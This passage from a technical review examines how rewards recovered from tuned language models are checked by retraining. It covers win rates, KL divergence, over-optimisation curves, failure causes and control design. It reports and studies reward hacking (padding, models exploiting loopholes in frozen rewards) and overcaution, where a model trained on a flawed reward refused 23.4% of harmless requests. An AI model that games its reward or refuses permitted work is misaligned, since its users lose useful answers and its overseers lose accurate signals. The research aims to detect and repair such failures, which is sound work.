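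The rows are in the same order on every measure, and the recovered rewards' rank correlations also match that order. If this holds up, a simple correlation predicts the outcome of retraining much better here than the standard checks did in the toxicity studies. But it is surprising for the order to be so consistent, because most neighbouring win rates differ by less than one point and each has an uncertainty of about two points, so we would expect noise to swap some of them.

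Each of these measures can miss a mismatch. If one model gives short, factual answers and the other gives long, friendly ones, each might win half the time. The shortfall in reward is an average, so a model that is too cautious on medical questions and too careless on legal ones could still have a shortfall of zero. The shortfall also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so the 0.26 for ArmoRM isn't necessarily a bigger loss than the 0.06 for UltraRM.

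The benchmarks mainly show that retraining did not damage the model's general abilities. RLHF for helpfulness may hardly change a model's knowledge or arithmetic, and the table gives no scores for the starting model. If the starting model already scored 54 on MMLU, a retrained model could match the original's score without learning anything from the recovered reward.

Comparing models on several behaviours makes an accidental match less likely. Hamidieh and colleagues tuned models to call software tools, and their target model had learned both to make correct calls and to keep its reasoning short. A model trained for only one of these goals matched the target on at most one of the two measures.

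### The scale of the reward

A reward fitted with this loss needs a KL coefficient of 1. Keeping the same PPO settings, with a coefficient of 0.1, should therefore have moved the retrained model much further from the reference model than the original was.

The settings printed for the repair experiments suggest why this didn't happen. In those experiments, the KL coefficient starts at 0.1, and the software then adjusts it to reach a target KL divergence, as in Bou and colleagues' runs. If the verification runs did the same, the adjustment would have corrected most of the error in scale. The reward would then have to supply only the direction of the change, which is an easier test than reproducing its size too.

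### How far apart the models still are

Beigi and colleagues describe the KL divergences of 0.021 to 0.034 as a minimal shift. Whether the shift is minimal depends on how far the original model was from the starting model. That distance comes from a second experiment, which compares contrastive IRL with two simpler ways of copying the original. The shares in the table are calculated from the printed scores.

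| Model | Average training reward | Share of the reward gap closed | Win rate against original | KL from original | Share of the KL removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.15 | 0% | 18.2% | 0.0458 | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on the original's replies | 3.78 | 68% | 38.5% | 0.0442 | 3% |
| Retrained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 94% | 48.1% | 0.024 | 48% |
| Tuned with DPO | 4.52 | 99% | 49.6% | 0.018 | 61% |
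| Original model | 4.55 | 100% | 50.0% | 0 | 100% |

Beigi and colleagues write that retraining recovers 96% to 99% of the original model's gain in reward, but this table gives 94%. The retrained model's shortfall here is 0.14, the same as the average for the five reward models, so this row may be an average over those runs. If so, the range of 96% to 99% can't be right, because runs that each recovered at least 96% can't average 94%. Measuring the shortfall against the original model's total score of 4.55, instead of its gain of 2.40, would put the recovery at 97%.

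The KL divergence is more surprising, because retraining removed only 48% of it. When two models are close, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in their log probabilities, so a retrained model that had gone 94% of the way from the starting model to the original in log probability would have removed over 99%. The remaining half must come from differences that neither the training reward nor the judge detects. Some of these could be due to chance, but the comparison doesn't include a reference rerun, which would show how much.

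The KL figures need some caution because Beigi and colleagues don't state whether they apply to a whole reply or a single token. The win rates are hard to reconcile with a whole-reply figure. If the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole replies is 0.0458 nats, the probability of any event can differ by at most 15 percentage points between the models. A judge with no bias towards the first or second reply would then prefer the starting model at least 35% of the time, but GPT-4 preferred it only 18.2% of the time.

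The figures are therefore probably per-token averages. *Features as Rewards* (2026), a paper on training models with signals from their internal states, explicitly reports KL divergence this way. For a reply of 200 tokens, 0.024 per token adds up to 4.8 nats. A typical reply from the retrained model would then be about 120 times as probable under that model as under the original. That is not a minimal shift, though it may be normal for two RLHF runs on the same reward.

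A misplaced decimal point could also explain the conflict. The appendix gives the KL divergence for the default setup as 0.021 in some tables and 0.21 in another. If the starting model's true distance was 0.458 and the retrained model's was 0.024, retraining removed 95% of the divergence and the match is very good. The 95% intervals also look misprinted. The one for RM-HH, 0.025 ± 0.03, includes negative values, which are impossible for a KL divergence. Anyone with the two models could settle the question by measuring the distances again.

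DPO gets closer to the original model than retraining does on every measure in the table. Beigi and colleagues expected this because DPO has no separate reward that could be wrong. The reward network and PPO therefore lose some of the information in the paired replies. Contrastive IRL has the advantage of producing a reward that an auditor can analyze.

### Finding and repairing reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues split the reward into parts by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each internal state using a few active features from a large dictionary, on the reward network's last hidden layer. The reward is a linear function of that layer, so it is approximately a sum of contributions from these features. For example, a feature that responds to needless caveats might add half a point whenever one appears.

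The team then looks for features that contribute more than usual to hacked replies, which requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking. The software compares each feature's average contribution on these examples with its contribution on random sets of the same size, typically 1,000 of them, and keeps the features that contribute unusually strongly to the hacking examples.

Beigi and colleagues tried this on three kinds of reward hacking: a synthetic one, a bias towards long answers, and excessive caution. For the length bias they found 22 features, which they sorted into elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. For excessive caution they found 19, covering refusal phrases, hedging and appeals to safety. The total contribution of the selected features separated hacked replies from clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple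 rules such as looking at length.

Three of the four repairs use reinforcement learning with a corrected reward or an added constraint. The fourth samples 16 replies per prompt from the original model, picks the best of those that rely little on the hacking features, and fine-tunes the model on it. In the excessive-caution case, the model trained on the flawed reward refused 23.4% of harmless requests. Training on a reward without the hacking features cut this to 10.8%, and adversarial shaping, the most effective repair here, cut it to 8.2%. The repaired models also refused slightly more of the harmful requests. Fine-tuning on selected replies cut refusals of harmless requests to 11.5%, but took 5 to 10 GPU-hours instead of 20 to 50.

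Beigi and colleagues don't report whether the hacking reappears in a model retrained on the unrepaired recovered reward, though this would be one of the most useful results for an auditor. Forward verification covers the five general reward models and doesn't measure padding or refusals of harmless requests. The repair experiments compare the repaired models with a model trained on the flawed reward itself, not with one trained on the full recovered reward.

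The missing comparison matters because a recovered reward that didn't capture the excessive caution would also produce fewer refusals. To rule this out, we would want to see refusals close to 23% after training on the full recovered reward, and a drop only after removing the features. The recovery probably didn't fail completely, since the detection results include features for refusal phrases in the reward, but we can't tell from these results whether those features are strong enough to make a new model refuse too much.

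Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on labelled examples is also a limitation, because someone has to know what the hacking looks like before the search starts. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) avoids this by using checkpoints saved during training. A language model reads how replies changed from one checkpoint to the next and suggests objectives in plain English. The method keeps the one that best explains the part of the reward not yet accounted for, then repeats. In one case study, it found that training had made a model more willing to discuss illegal acts, an incentive that other methods rarely detected. But it needs the checkpoints and the scores from the actual reward, so it suits a developer checking its own model better than an outsider.

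### When the aim is to beat the original

Most researchers who train language models on recovered rewards aren't trying to reproduce an existing model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, describes the usual setup. Ordinary fine-tuning makes expert demonstrations as probable as possible. IRL has the same goal but also requires the model to be optimal for some reward. The developer can then keep training the model on that reward, using new text that the model generates.

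In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) recover a reward from a model that was fine-tuned on 100,000 demonstrations and never went through RLHF. They save a copy of the model halfway through fine-tuning. The reward for each token is its log probability under the finished model minus its log probability under the halfway copy, so tokens that became more probable in the second half of fine-tuning have a positive reward.

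In one example, a woman earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the researchers changed a correct solution to multiply by 2.2 instead. The reward dropped at the incorrect digit and changed little for most other tokens, so the mistake could be located, which would not be possible with a single score for the whole answer.

The team then trained the fine-tuned model further on this reward. According to GPT-4o, the new models beat the fine-tuned ones in 55% to 67% of comparisons, across four starting models and three sets of prompts. When the team left out the halfway copy and used only the finished model's log probabilities as the reward, the win rates fell to between 40% and 51%, because every extra token then lowered the total reward, giving the model an incentive to stop early.

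The same reward could test reproduction if the training settings were different. Over a whole reply, the token rewards add up to the log ratio of the probabilities that the finished model and the halfway copy give that reply. Training the halfway copy on this reward with a KL coefficient of 1 should, in theory, return the finished model. Li and colleagues instead start from the finished model and use a coefficient of 0.00001. If the penalty applies to distance from the finished model, as is usual, the theoretical optimum adds 100,000 times the change from the second half of fine-tuning. Real training stops long before reaching that optimum, but it pushes the model further in a direction that fine-tuning had already taken.

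A 62% win rate is a success for a developer who wants better answers, but in a reproduction test it would mean the models don't match. An auditor couldn't tell from the win rate whether the recovered reward had exaggerated the original incentives or introduced new ones.

A win rate near 50% is not enough evidence on its own. One of Li's less successful runs, which gave the whole reward at the end of each reply, won 47% to 50% of comparisons on Mistral-7B, about the same as Beigi's retrained models. But Li's run started from the same fine-tuned model it was compared against, so it would have scored 50% with no training. Beigi's models rose from about 18%, which makes their result much more informative.

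In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng et al. (2026) have a similar aim for safety. They learn separate rewards from demonstrations in seven categories of harm, then scale the reward to each task's difficulty. They test whether the resulting model is safer than models trained with other methods and still useful.

In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) learned a reward for the steps of a solution. They collected four solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to each of 7,000 maths and 7,000 coding problems. They trained the reward to score these solutions above failed attempts by a small Qwen model, while training the Qwen model to increase its reward. In the main experiments, the Qwen model's training also used a check of the final answer, which counted 10 to 20 times as much as the learned reward. Adding the learned reward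 raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 38.4% to 41.6% in maths and from 35.5% to 39.8% in coding.

In another experiment, much closer to re-RLHF, they froze the learned reward and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on other maths problems, without checking the answers. The new model did about as well as one trained with answer checks. However, they had to add a penalty for badly formatted answers to limit reward hacking, so the learned reward was not quite enough by itself.

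In a related result, a smaller model improved when trained with the learned reward alone, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that they had recovered the hidden reward behind the expert's solutions. The result doesn't establish this, because any reward that favours correct reasoning could raise accuracy, and they never compare the trained models with Claude's behaviour. Their method also counts the Qwen model's own correct solutions as expert examples, so the reward is learned partly from the answer key. Replacing Claude with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from a Chinese company, gave similar accuracy, so a developer can use a cheaper expert. But if the reward is meant to describe Claude in particular, learning it from DeepSeek-R1's solutions should produce a noticeably different model, and accuracy alone can't show whether it did.

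## Why do some recovered rewards fail when a new model is trained on them?

Researchers fit a recovered reward to text from two finished models. The retrained model begins as one of them and should end up like the other, but during training it writes text that neither was likely to write. The data hardly constrain the reward for such text, and training pushes the model towards whatever the reward scores too highly. Some runs fail even when the reward is good, because the optimiser stops early or gets stuck.

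### How a tiny error grows

Suppose the starting model produces a meaningless fragment once in 100,000 outputs. A sample of 20,000 outputs would probably contain no fragments. Suppose also that the true reward is the same for every output, and the recovered reward is correct except that it scores fragments 1.5 points too high. Its mean squared error on the starting model's text is about 0.00002, and no test on held-out pairs would detect the problem.

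With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy under this reward multiplies the odds of a fragment by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, so fragments make up 97% of its text. A reward can have a very low average error and still lead to a terrible policy, because the average is taken over the starting model's text, not the new model's. With a coefficient of 1, the same error would raise the frequency of fragments to only about one in 22,000.

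A real run may never end up producing fragments, because training can't reinforce them unless the model happens to write one. But learned rewards usually give similar texts similar scores, so short, choppy sentences would probably score a little too high as well, and training could move the model toward fragments in small steps.

### Frozen rewards in games and simulated robots

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found this kind of failure in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Instead, a reward model learned from comparisons of short clips of play, and the agent trained on the rewards this model predicted while new comparisons kept arriving. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

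New agents trained on the finished reward did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside it, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, because the new agents had learned to exploit loopholes in the reward. During joint training, new comparisons could penalise a loophole soon after the agent began to use it, and Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. Re-RLHF lacks this correction because it always uses a frozen reward.

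McKinney and colleagues, who named relearning failure, looked for its causes. One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot earns reward for running fast with little effort. A simulated labeller compared movements produced by an agent called the sampler. The team trained the sampler for either 1 million or 8 million steps in total, with the same number of comparisons. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each finished reward. The samplers trained for longer ran better, but the new agents trained on the resulting rewards ran worse.

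McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that some recovered rewards fail because the comparison data contain too few examples of intermediate behavior. In a run with 8 million steps, most of the clips showed good running, and few showed the stages between flailing and running. A new agent starts with random movements, so it needs guidance on those stages. The hypothesis did not hold in a small grid world, where longer sampler training moved the learned reward further from the true one on a standard distance measure but did not harm the new agents.

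Another of their grid worlds had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. Samplers seldom visited the other room, so the reward network's scores there were largely arbitrary. With a single network, some new agents did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. The team then averaged five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the data. The networks made different errors in the unfamiliar room, so averaging reduced the scores that were wrongly high, and every new agent did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five, so the benefit of averaging showed up only when new agents were trained.

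Re-RLHF for language models has an easier start than HalfCheetah because the retrained model begins as the starting model, whose text makes up half of the data, and the KL penalty discourages large changes. But the data contain little half-detoxified text and little text more extreme than anything the original model writes. These gaps may be enough to make retraining fail, as when training on Bou and colleagues' round-1 reward produced fragments. If the HalfCheetah result also holds for language models, a heavily tuned original model could yield a worse reward than a lightly tuned one, because its text has less in common with the starting model's.

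### Repaired rewards and longer training

A reward should hold up better if its training data include the behaviour it encourages. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested a method that collects such data. It starts with a flawed, handwritten reward and trains a policy on it. A labeller compares that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and a network learns a correction to the reward from these comparisons. The cycle repeats with the corrected reward.

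Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards, using three random seeds. In simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing, the new policies did nearly as well as possible under the true reward. When the team trained for longer than they had during the repair, results held up for traffic and improved for lockdowns, but the insulin policy got worse. They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This advice is practical, but it limits the insulin reward to runs of a certain length. A short re-RLHF run could hide a similar flaw.

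### The curve of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows as the tuned model moves away from its starting point. A large reward model took the place of human labellers, so its score counted as the true reward. The team trained smaller reward models on its judgements and tuned a language model on those. The small model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

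$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the small reward model and the amount of data. The small model's own score eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$.

In re-RLHF, the training reward corresponds to the large model's score and the recovered reward to the small model's. The table shows the formula's results when the recovered reward equals $d$, using $a=1$ and $b=0.4$ as illustrative values.

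| KL from starting model (nats) | Recovered reward | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.0 |

The gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where its derivative is zero, and falls back to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$. The KL divergence there is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large as at the peak.

The training reward is 1.5 at a KL divergence of 5 nats and again at 50. A retrained model could therefore match the original's average training reward after moving much further from the starting model, and only the KL divergence or the text would show the difference. Re-RLHF has a natural stopping point that ordinary RLHF lacks, because the retrained model only needs to move as far as the original did. If the curve peaks beyond that distance, over-optimisation need not invalidate the test.

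In these experiments, the KL penalty only made the model stop earlier along the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The amount of data mattered more. Reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times did not. The improvement after Bou and colleagues' first round therefore more likely came from extra pairs than from extra steps, though their reward model was very different.

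*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for this curve also fits methods that tune a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The true reward was approximated with GPT-4's judgements.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a model can safely move, given the amount of data behind its reward. In their simplified model, every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain is at most

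$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that a given response suits the prompt. The data term comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of which suit the prompt, and the best of $n$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. The data contain no information about any other response, so a larger KL budget eventually stops helping. By this rule, doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra movement.

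The team tested the rule with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The largest achievable gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$, which grows by only about 40% from the fewest comparisons to the most. For the smallest reward models, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted outputs that a fixed model had written, so they didn't test what happens during training. Real reward models also generalise between similar texts, which the simplified model rules out. Still, if an original model has moved far from its starting model, collecting more comparisons will probably be a slow way to make the recovered reward reliable over the whole distance.

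### Rewards that pass the same test and train different models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, using five pretraining runs that differed only in random seed and five fine-tuning runs from each. The 25 models in each set performed almost identically on held-out data. On a summarisation task, for example, the smallest models averaged 65.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

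Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about the best of 16 outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues then ran RLHF on one reward model at a time and had the others rank the tuned model's outputs. Agreement between the rankings fell during training, especially with a small KL coefficient. Held-out accuracy could not predict this, because held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, and accuracy on them is weak evidence of how a reward model will judge the new outputs that RLHF produces.

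Averaging five reward models helped, especially when they came from different pretraining runs, but it did not remove the errors that all five shared. Models tuned for factual summaries still wrote summaries that were too short, and assistants tuned for helpfulness still overused stock answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the general pattern. As an ensemble grows, the tuned policy approaches the best policy for the average reward, so independent errors cancel out but a shared bias remains.

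The toxicity studies recover rewards by fitting small scoring heads on top of a single frozen encoder. The encoder's errors carry over to every head, so they also affect an average over Bou and colleagues' posterior. This seriously limits averaging as a safeguard, and an ensemble with several different encoders would be a better one.

Each Bradley-Terry reward has its own arbitrary zero point for each prompt, so the scores from several reward models can be averaged, but their median or minimum is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

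### Accurate rewards that train slowly

A reward can also fail because it varies too little across the starting model's outputs, which makes training slow. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the reward over these outputs. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. In a simplified setting, they also construct a perfectly accurate reward with which a model trains arbitrarily more slowly than with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly.

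Recovered rewards are especially prone to having high pairwise accuracy but failing in training. Pairwise accuracy measures how often the reward scores the original model's output above the starting model's, while early training depends on score differences among the starting model's own outputs. Suppose the original model opens every reply with "Certainly", and the starting model does so once in 100,000 replies. A reward that only checks for this word would rank nearly every pair correctly. But it would give almost all of the starting model's replies the same score, so training would have almost nothing to reinforce.

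The variance also depends on which model generates the responses. Razin and colleagues show that a reward that works well for one language model can give nearly equal scores to another model's responses. This adds to the risk of substituting an open model when the original starting model is unavailable.

### When the optimiser is at fault

In the "Certainly" example, the reward correctly identifies something that tuning changed, but the starting model hardly ever produces it. A model's coverage is how much probability it gives to the desired outputs. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of coverage by rewarding models only for producing a particular line from a film. The table shows how often each model produced the line.

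| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then improved quickly. A reward that gave partial credit for similar sentences raised Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%. Recovered rewards score every output, so they often give partial credit too. This helps the retrained model reach behaviour that the starting model rarely shows, but can also lead it step by step to an error it would almost never have found by chance.

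In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that coverage can be good at the start of training and still collapse later, even when every gradient is exact. They study REINFORCE, the simple algorithm that PPO builds on.

For example, suppose the best reply has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%. A decent reply has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 40%, and a hundred useless replies with zero reward share the remaining 50%. The average reward is 0.46. REINFORCE raises the model's internal score for each reply by its probability times its advantage over the average, which is $0.4\times0.44=0.176$ for the decent reply and $0.1\times0.54=0.054$ for the best one. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the decent reply's probability rises to 44% and the best reply's falls to 9.8%, even though the average reward rises to 0.49.

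Huang and colleagues construct a worst case in which the best reply becomes so rare that training stalls on a long plateau. Getting closer to the maximum reward then takes exponentially more steps. Re-RLHF aims for a softer target than the maximum, so their theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but similar dynamics could slow it down.

A KL penalty does not reliably prevent the collapse. A weak penalty can still let the model move away from the best replies, while a strong one keeps it so close to the starting model that it improves little. Huang and colleagues suggest resetting the penalty's reference model to the latest model at regular intervals, so that each round can use a strong penalty.

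Anyone who resets the reference model between rounds of re-RLHF has to adjust the KL coefficient, because each reset changes the optimum. By the formula for the optimum, ten complete rounds with a coefficient of $10\beta$ multiply each starting probability by $e^{r/(10\beta)}$ ten times, apart from normalisation. This gives the same model as one complete round with a coefficient of $\beta$, so an eleventh round would overshoot it.

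### Reading the training curves

These problems show up differently during training. In the table, "the original's score" means the original model's average score on the recovered reward. An auditor can compute this score without knowing the training reward.

| Cause | Recovered reward | KL from starting model | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the reward | Keeps rising past the original's score | Keeps rising | Improves, then gets worse or stops making sense |
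| Too few steps | Still rising at the end | Still rising at the end | Partway to the original |
| KL coefficient too large | Levels off below the original's score | Levels off too early | Partway to the original |
| KL coefficient too small | Levels off above the original's score | Passes the original's distance | Exaggerates what tuning changed |
| Poor coverage, or a nearly flat reward | Flat, sometimes followed by a sudden rise | Close to zero until the rise | Unchanged until the rise |
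| Coverage collapse | Rises, then stays on a long plateau | Moves early, then stalls | Repeats decent replies and loses the best ones |

A wrong reward scale looks the same as a wrong KL coefficient. Software that steers the run towards a preset KL divergence hides both problems, and it can also keep the KL curve from rising when the model exploits errors in the reward.

A model can change during training even when its reward curve stays flat. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3, an open model, on random rewards. With 10,000 varied prompts, its outputs became more random, and around step 400 its scores for maths, general knowledge and following instructions collapsed at the same time. With only 100 maths prompts, its score on school-level maths problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while the other two scores fell by only two or three points. A recovered reward gives the same text the same score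 every time, so a model can usually learn to score higher, even if the scores have nothing to do with the original tuning.

Several rows of the table look alike, so it helps to compare the original and retrained models on the objective that retraining maximises, which is the average recovered reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. If the original model scores higher, retraining has not found the best policy. If the retrained model scores at least as high but behaves differently, the original is not the best policy under that reward and $\beta$, so further training is unlikely to reproduce it.

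This comparison requires the probabilities that each model and the starting model assign to that model's outputs, which researchers have for models they tuned themselves. If a model that writes fragments did better on this measure than a fluent original, the problem would be the reward or its coefficient, and more training steps would not restore full sentences.

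## How should the test be designed so that a match means something?

A match between the retrained and original models supports the recovered reward only if a wrong reward would probably not have produced one. A good test therefore also includes models trained on wrong rewards, and measures how closely retraining with the correct reward reproduces the original model. Researchers should write down the choices below before the first retraining run, because each of them can be adjusted afterwards to produce a match.

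### Choosing the target

If the original training reward is known, the right target is the group of models it produces, which includes the original and the reference reruns. Retraining with the recovered reward has succeeded if the resulting models are about as far from the original as the reference reruns are.

Researchers can run RLHF five times on the training reward and treat each resulting model as an original, with the other four as its reference reruns. They can then recover a separate reward from each original and train one new model on each recovered reward. This takes ten RLHF runs and produces five retrained models to compare with their originals and reference reruns, so the result doesn't depend on a single lucky original or extraction.

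Retraining many times on a single recovered reward is a poor use of compute. Suppose toxicity varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between separately recovered rewards and 0.5 points between training runs on the same reward. Average toxicity would then have a standard error of 1.5 points with fifteen runs on one reward, but 0.7 points with three runs on each of five rewards. McKinney and colleagues used this kind of nested design for their simulated robots.

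An auditor who doesn't know the training reward cannot make reference reruns, but can check the method on a model whose reward is known. The retrained model is one, so the auditor can treat it as the original in a second round of extraction and retraining. If the second round fails, the method cannot reproduce even a known reward in this setting, and the auditor can learn little from a mismatch in the first round. This check is easier than the real audit, though, because the method can certainly express the known reward.

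### What to hold fixed

Only the reward should differ between the original run and the retraining run. The starting model, training prompts, output length, sampling settings, optimiser and batch size should stay the same.

The KL coefficient needs more care, because a Bradley-Terry fit returns the training reward already divided by the original coefficient $\beta$. One solution is to multiply the recovered reward by $\beta$ and keep $\beta$ as the coefficient. This objective is $\beta$ times the one that uses the unscaled recovered reward and a coefficient of 1, so the optimum is the same, but the rewards are about as large as those in the original run. The best learning rate depends on the size of the rewards. McKinney and colleagues normalised their learned rewards for this reason, but with a KL penalty, researchers who do so must scale the coefficient by the same factor.

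With a max-margin reward, researchers have to tune the KL coefficient until the new model is as far from the starting model as the original is, so a match in that distance no longer counts as evidence. Target-KL control has the same drawback, so it is better to switch it off.

The test needs separate sets of prompts for extraction, retraining, deciding when to stop and final evaluation, with near-duplicates removed across the four sets. A fifth set should contain a different kind of prompt, such as customer complaints if the others are openings of web comments. A reward that depends on features specific to one prompt collection may work on the first four sets but fail on the fifth.

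If extraction produces several rewards, researchers should retrain on all of them or choose one by a rule that ignores the target behaviour, such as the likelihood of held-out pairs.

### When to stop

Suppose toxicity falls from 20% to 2% during retraining, and the original model's toxicity is 8%. The run must pass through 8% on the way down. Anyone who picks the checkpoint by its toxicity can therefore get a match from any reward that lowers toxicity far enough.

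The stopping rule should use only quantities available without the training reward. One reasonable rule is to end training when the recovered reward minus the KL penalty, measured on the stopping prompts, has not risen for a set number of steps. Training for the same number of steps as the original run is less suitable, because if that run stopped early, a retraining run of the same length would probably fall short of it.

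Longer training also gives the model more time to exploit errors in the reward. Researchers should therefore report both the final checkpoint and the one at the original model's step count, and state in advance which is the main result. If only one of them matches, the match depends on the stopping rule.

### Controls

| Control | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Reference reruns on the training reward | The remaining difference is ordinary variation between runs |
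| A random or shuffled reward | Any reinforcement learning would have changed the model this way |
| An off-the-shelf classifier or a word list | Any sensible reward would have done it |
| Fine-tuning directly on the original's outputs | Copying would have done it without a reward |

The noise floor is the distance between reference reruns, which differ only by chance. Researchers should compute it separately for each measure, because two reruns may agree closely on toxicity but differ widely in length.

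A random reward is worth including as a comparison because it has sometimes done surprisingly well. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. If the model rewarded for correct answers were the original in a re-RLHF test, the random reward would have closed 74% of the gap between the starting model and the original. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

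In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how much such results depend on the starting model and on luck. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, on the same answers with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs on one set of answers, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The earlier checkpoint never finished above 9.5%. A random-reward control therefore needs several seeds and the same starting model as the retraining runs.

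These experiments tested mathematics, but the same could be true of toxicity. A starting model that has already learned from polite conversations may become more polite under almost any further training.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defines a random reward as a coin toss that is independent of both prompt and output. Training with this uninformative reward tests whether the optimiser alone causes the change. To test the extraction method too, researchers can shuffle the labels that record which model wrote each text, fit a new reward and retrain on it. Any detoxification that follows must come from the encoder, the training procedure or chance.

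*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses an inverted reward as one of its controls, giving 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones. The equivalent control in re-RLHF is to train on the recovered reward with its sign reversed, which should make the model more toxic. If both versions reduce toxicity, the content of the reward is not the cause.

A reward fitted to shuffled labels will often give similar scores to all texts, so the KL penalty would keep the model where it started. This control would then fail to match the original model simply because its reward varied too little. For a fair comparison, researchers should rescale the shuffled-label reward to have the same standard deviation as the recovered reward over the starting model's outputs.

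The off-the-shelf reward should come from people who had nothing to do with the original training. For toxicity, it could be a classifier trained on different data, or a penalty for each word on a public list of insults. Researchers should tune the KL coefficient until training with this reward moves the model as far as the original tuning did. If a model trained with the word list matches the original's toxicity rate, then a match on that rate is weak evidence for the recovered reward. The model trained with the recovered reward would then have to match the original more closely than the word-list model does on a finer measure, such as which prompts still produce toxic text.

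For the copying control, researchers fine-tune the starting model on the same outputs that they used for extraction. They could also run DPO on the same pairs, which also uses the starting model's outputs. The comparison is most informative on the unfamiliar complaint prompts, because a copied model may reproduce the original's phrasing on familiar prompts without learning what the tuning rewarded. If the retrained model matches the original on complaints and the copied model doesn't, the reward probably generalises beyond the sampled text. If the copied model matches the original just as well on all prompts, the reward may still be useful to read, but the retrained model's match gives little reason to trust it.

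Joselowitz and colleagues, Patel and colleagues, and Bou and colleagues report no random-reward, off-the-shelf or copying controls in their published toxicity studies. Beigi and colleagues include copying controls but no reference reruns or control rewards.

### Measures, from coarse to fine

The test should first measure the rate of the target behaviour, because the other results are hard to interpret without it. It should then measure behaviours that the training reward did not target directly, such as reply length, refusals, fluency and scores on general benchmarks. These can show that a model stopped being toxic because it stopped writing sentences, as happened with Bou and colleagues' first-round reward. Fluency can be measured by the text's probability under a separate language model, but human readers should check a sample, because repetitive text can also be highly probable.

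Comparing the models prompt by prompt tests whether they misbehave on the same prompts, but raw agreement is misleading for rare behaviours. If two models are each toxic on 6% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated, they still agree on $0.94^2 + 0.06^2$, or about 89%, of prompts. A better method is to sample perhaps 20 outputs per prompt from each model, estimate each model's toxicity rate on every prompt, and correlate the two sets of rates. Because each rate is an estimate, even two batches from the same model will not correlate perfectly, so the correlation between two batches from the original model is the highest value to expect.

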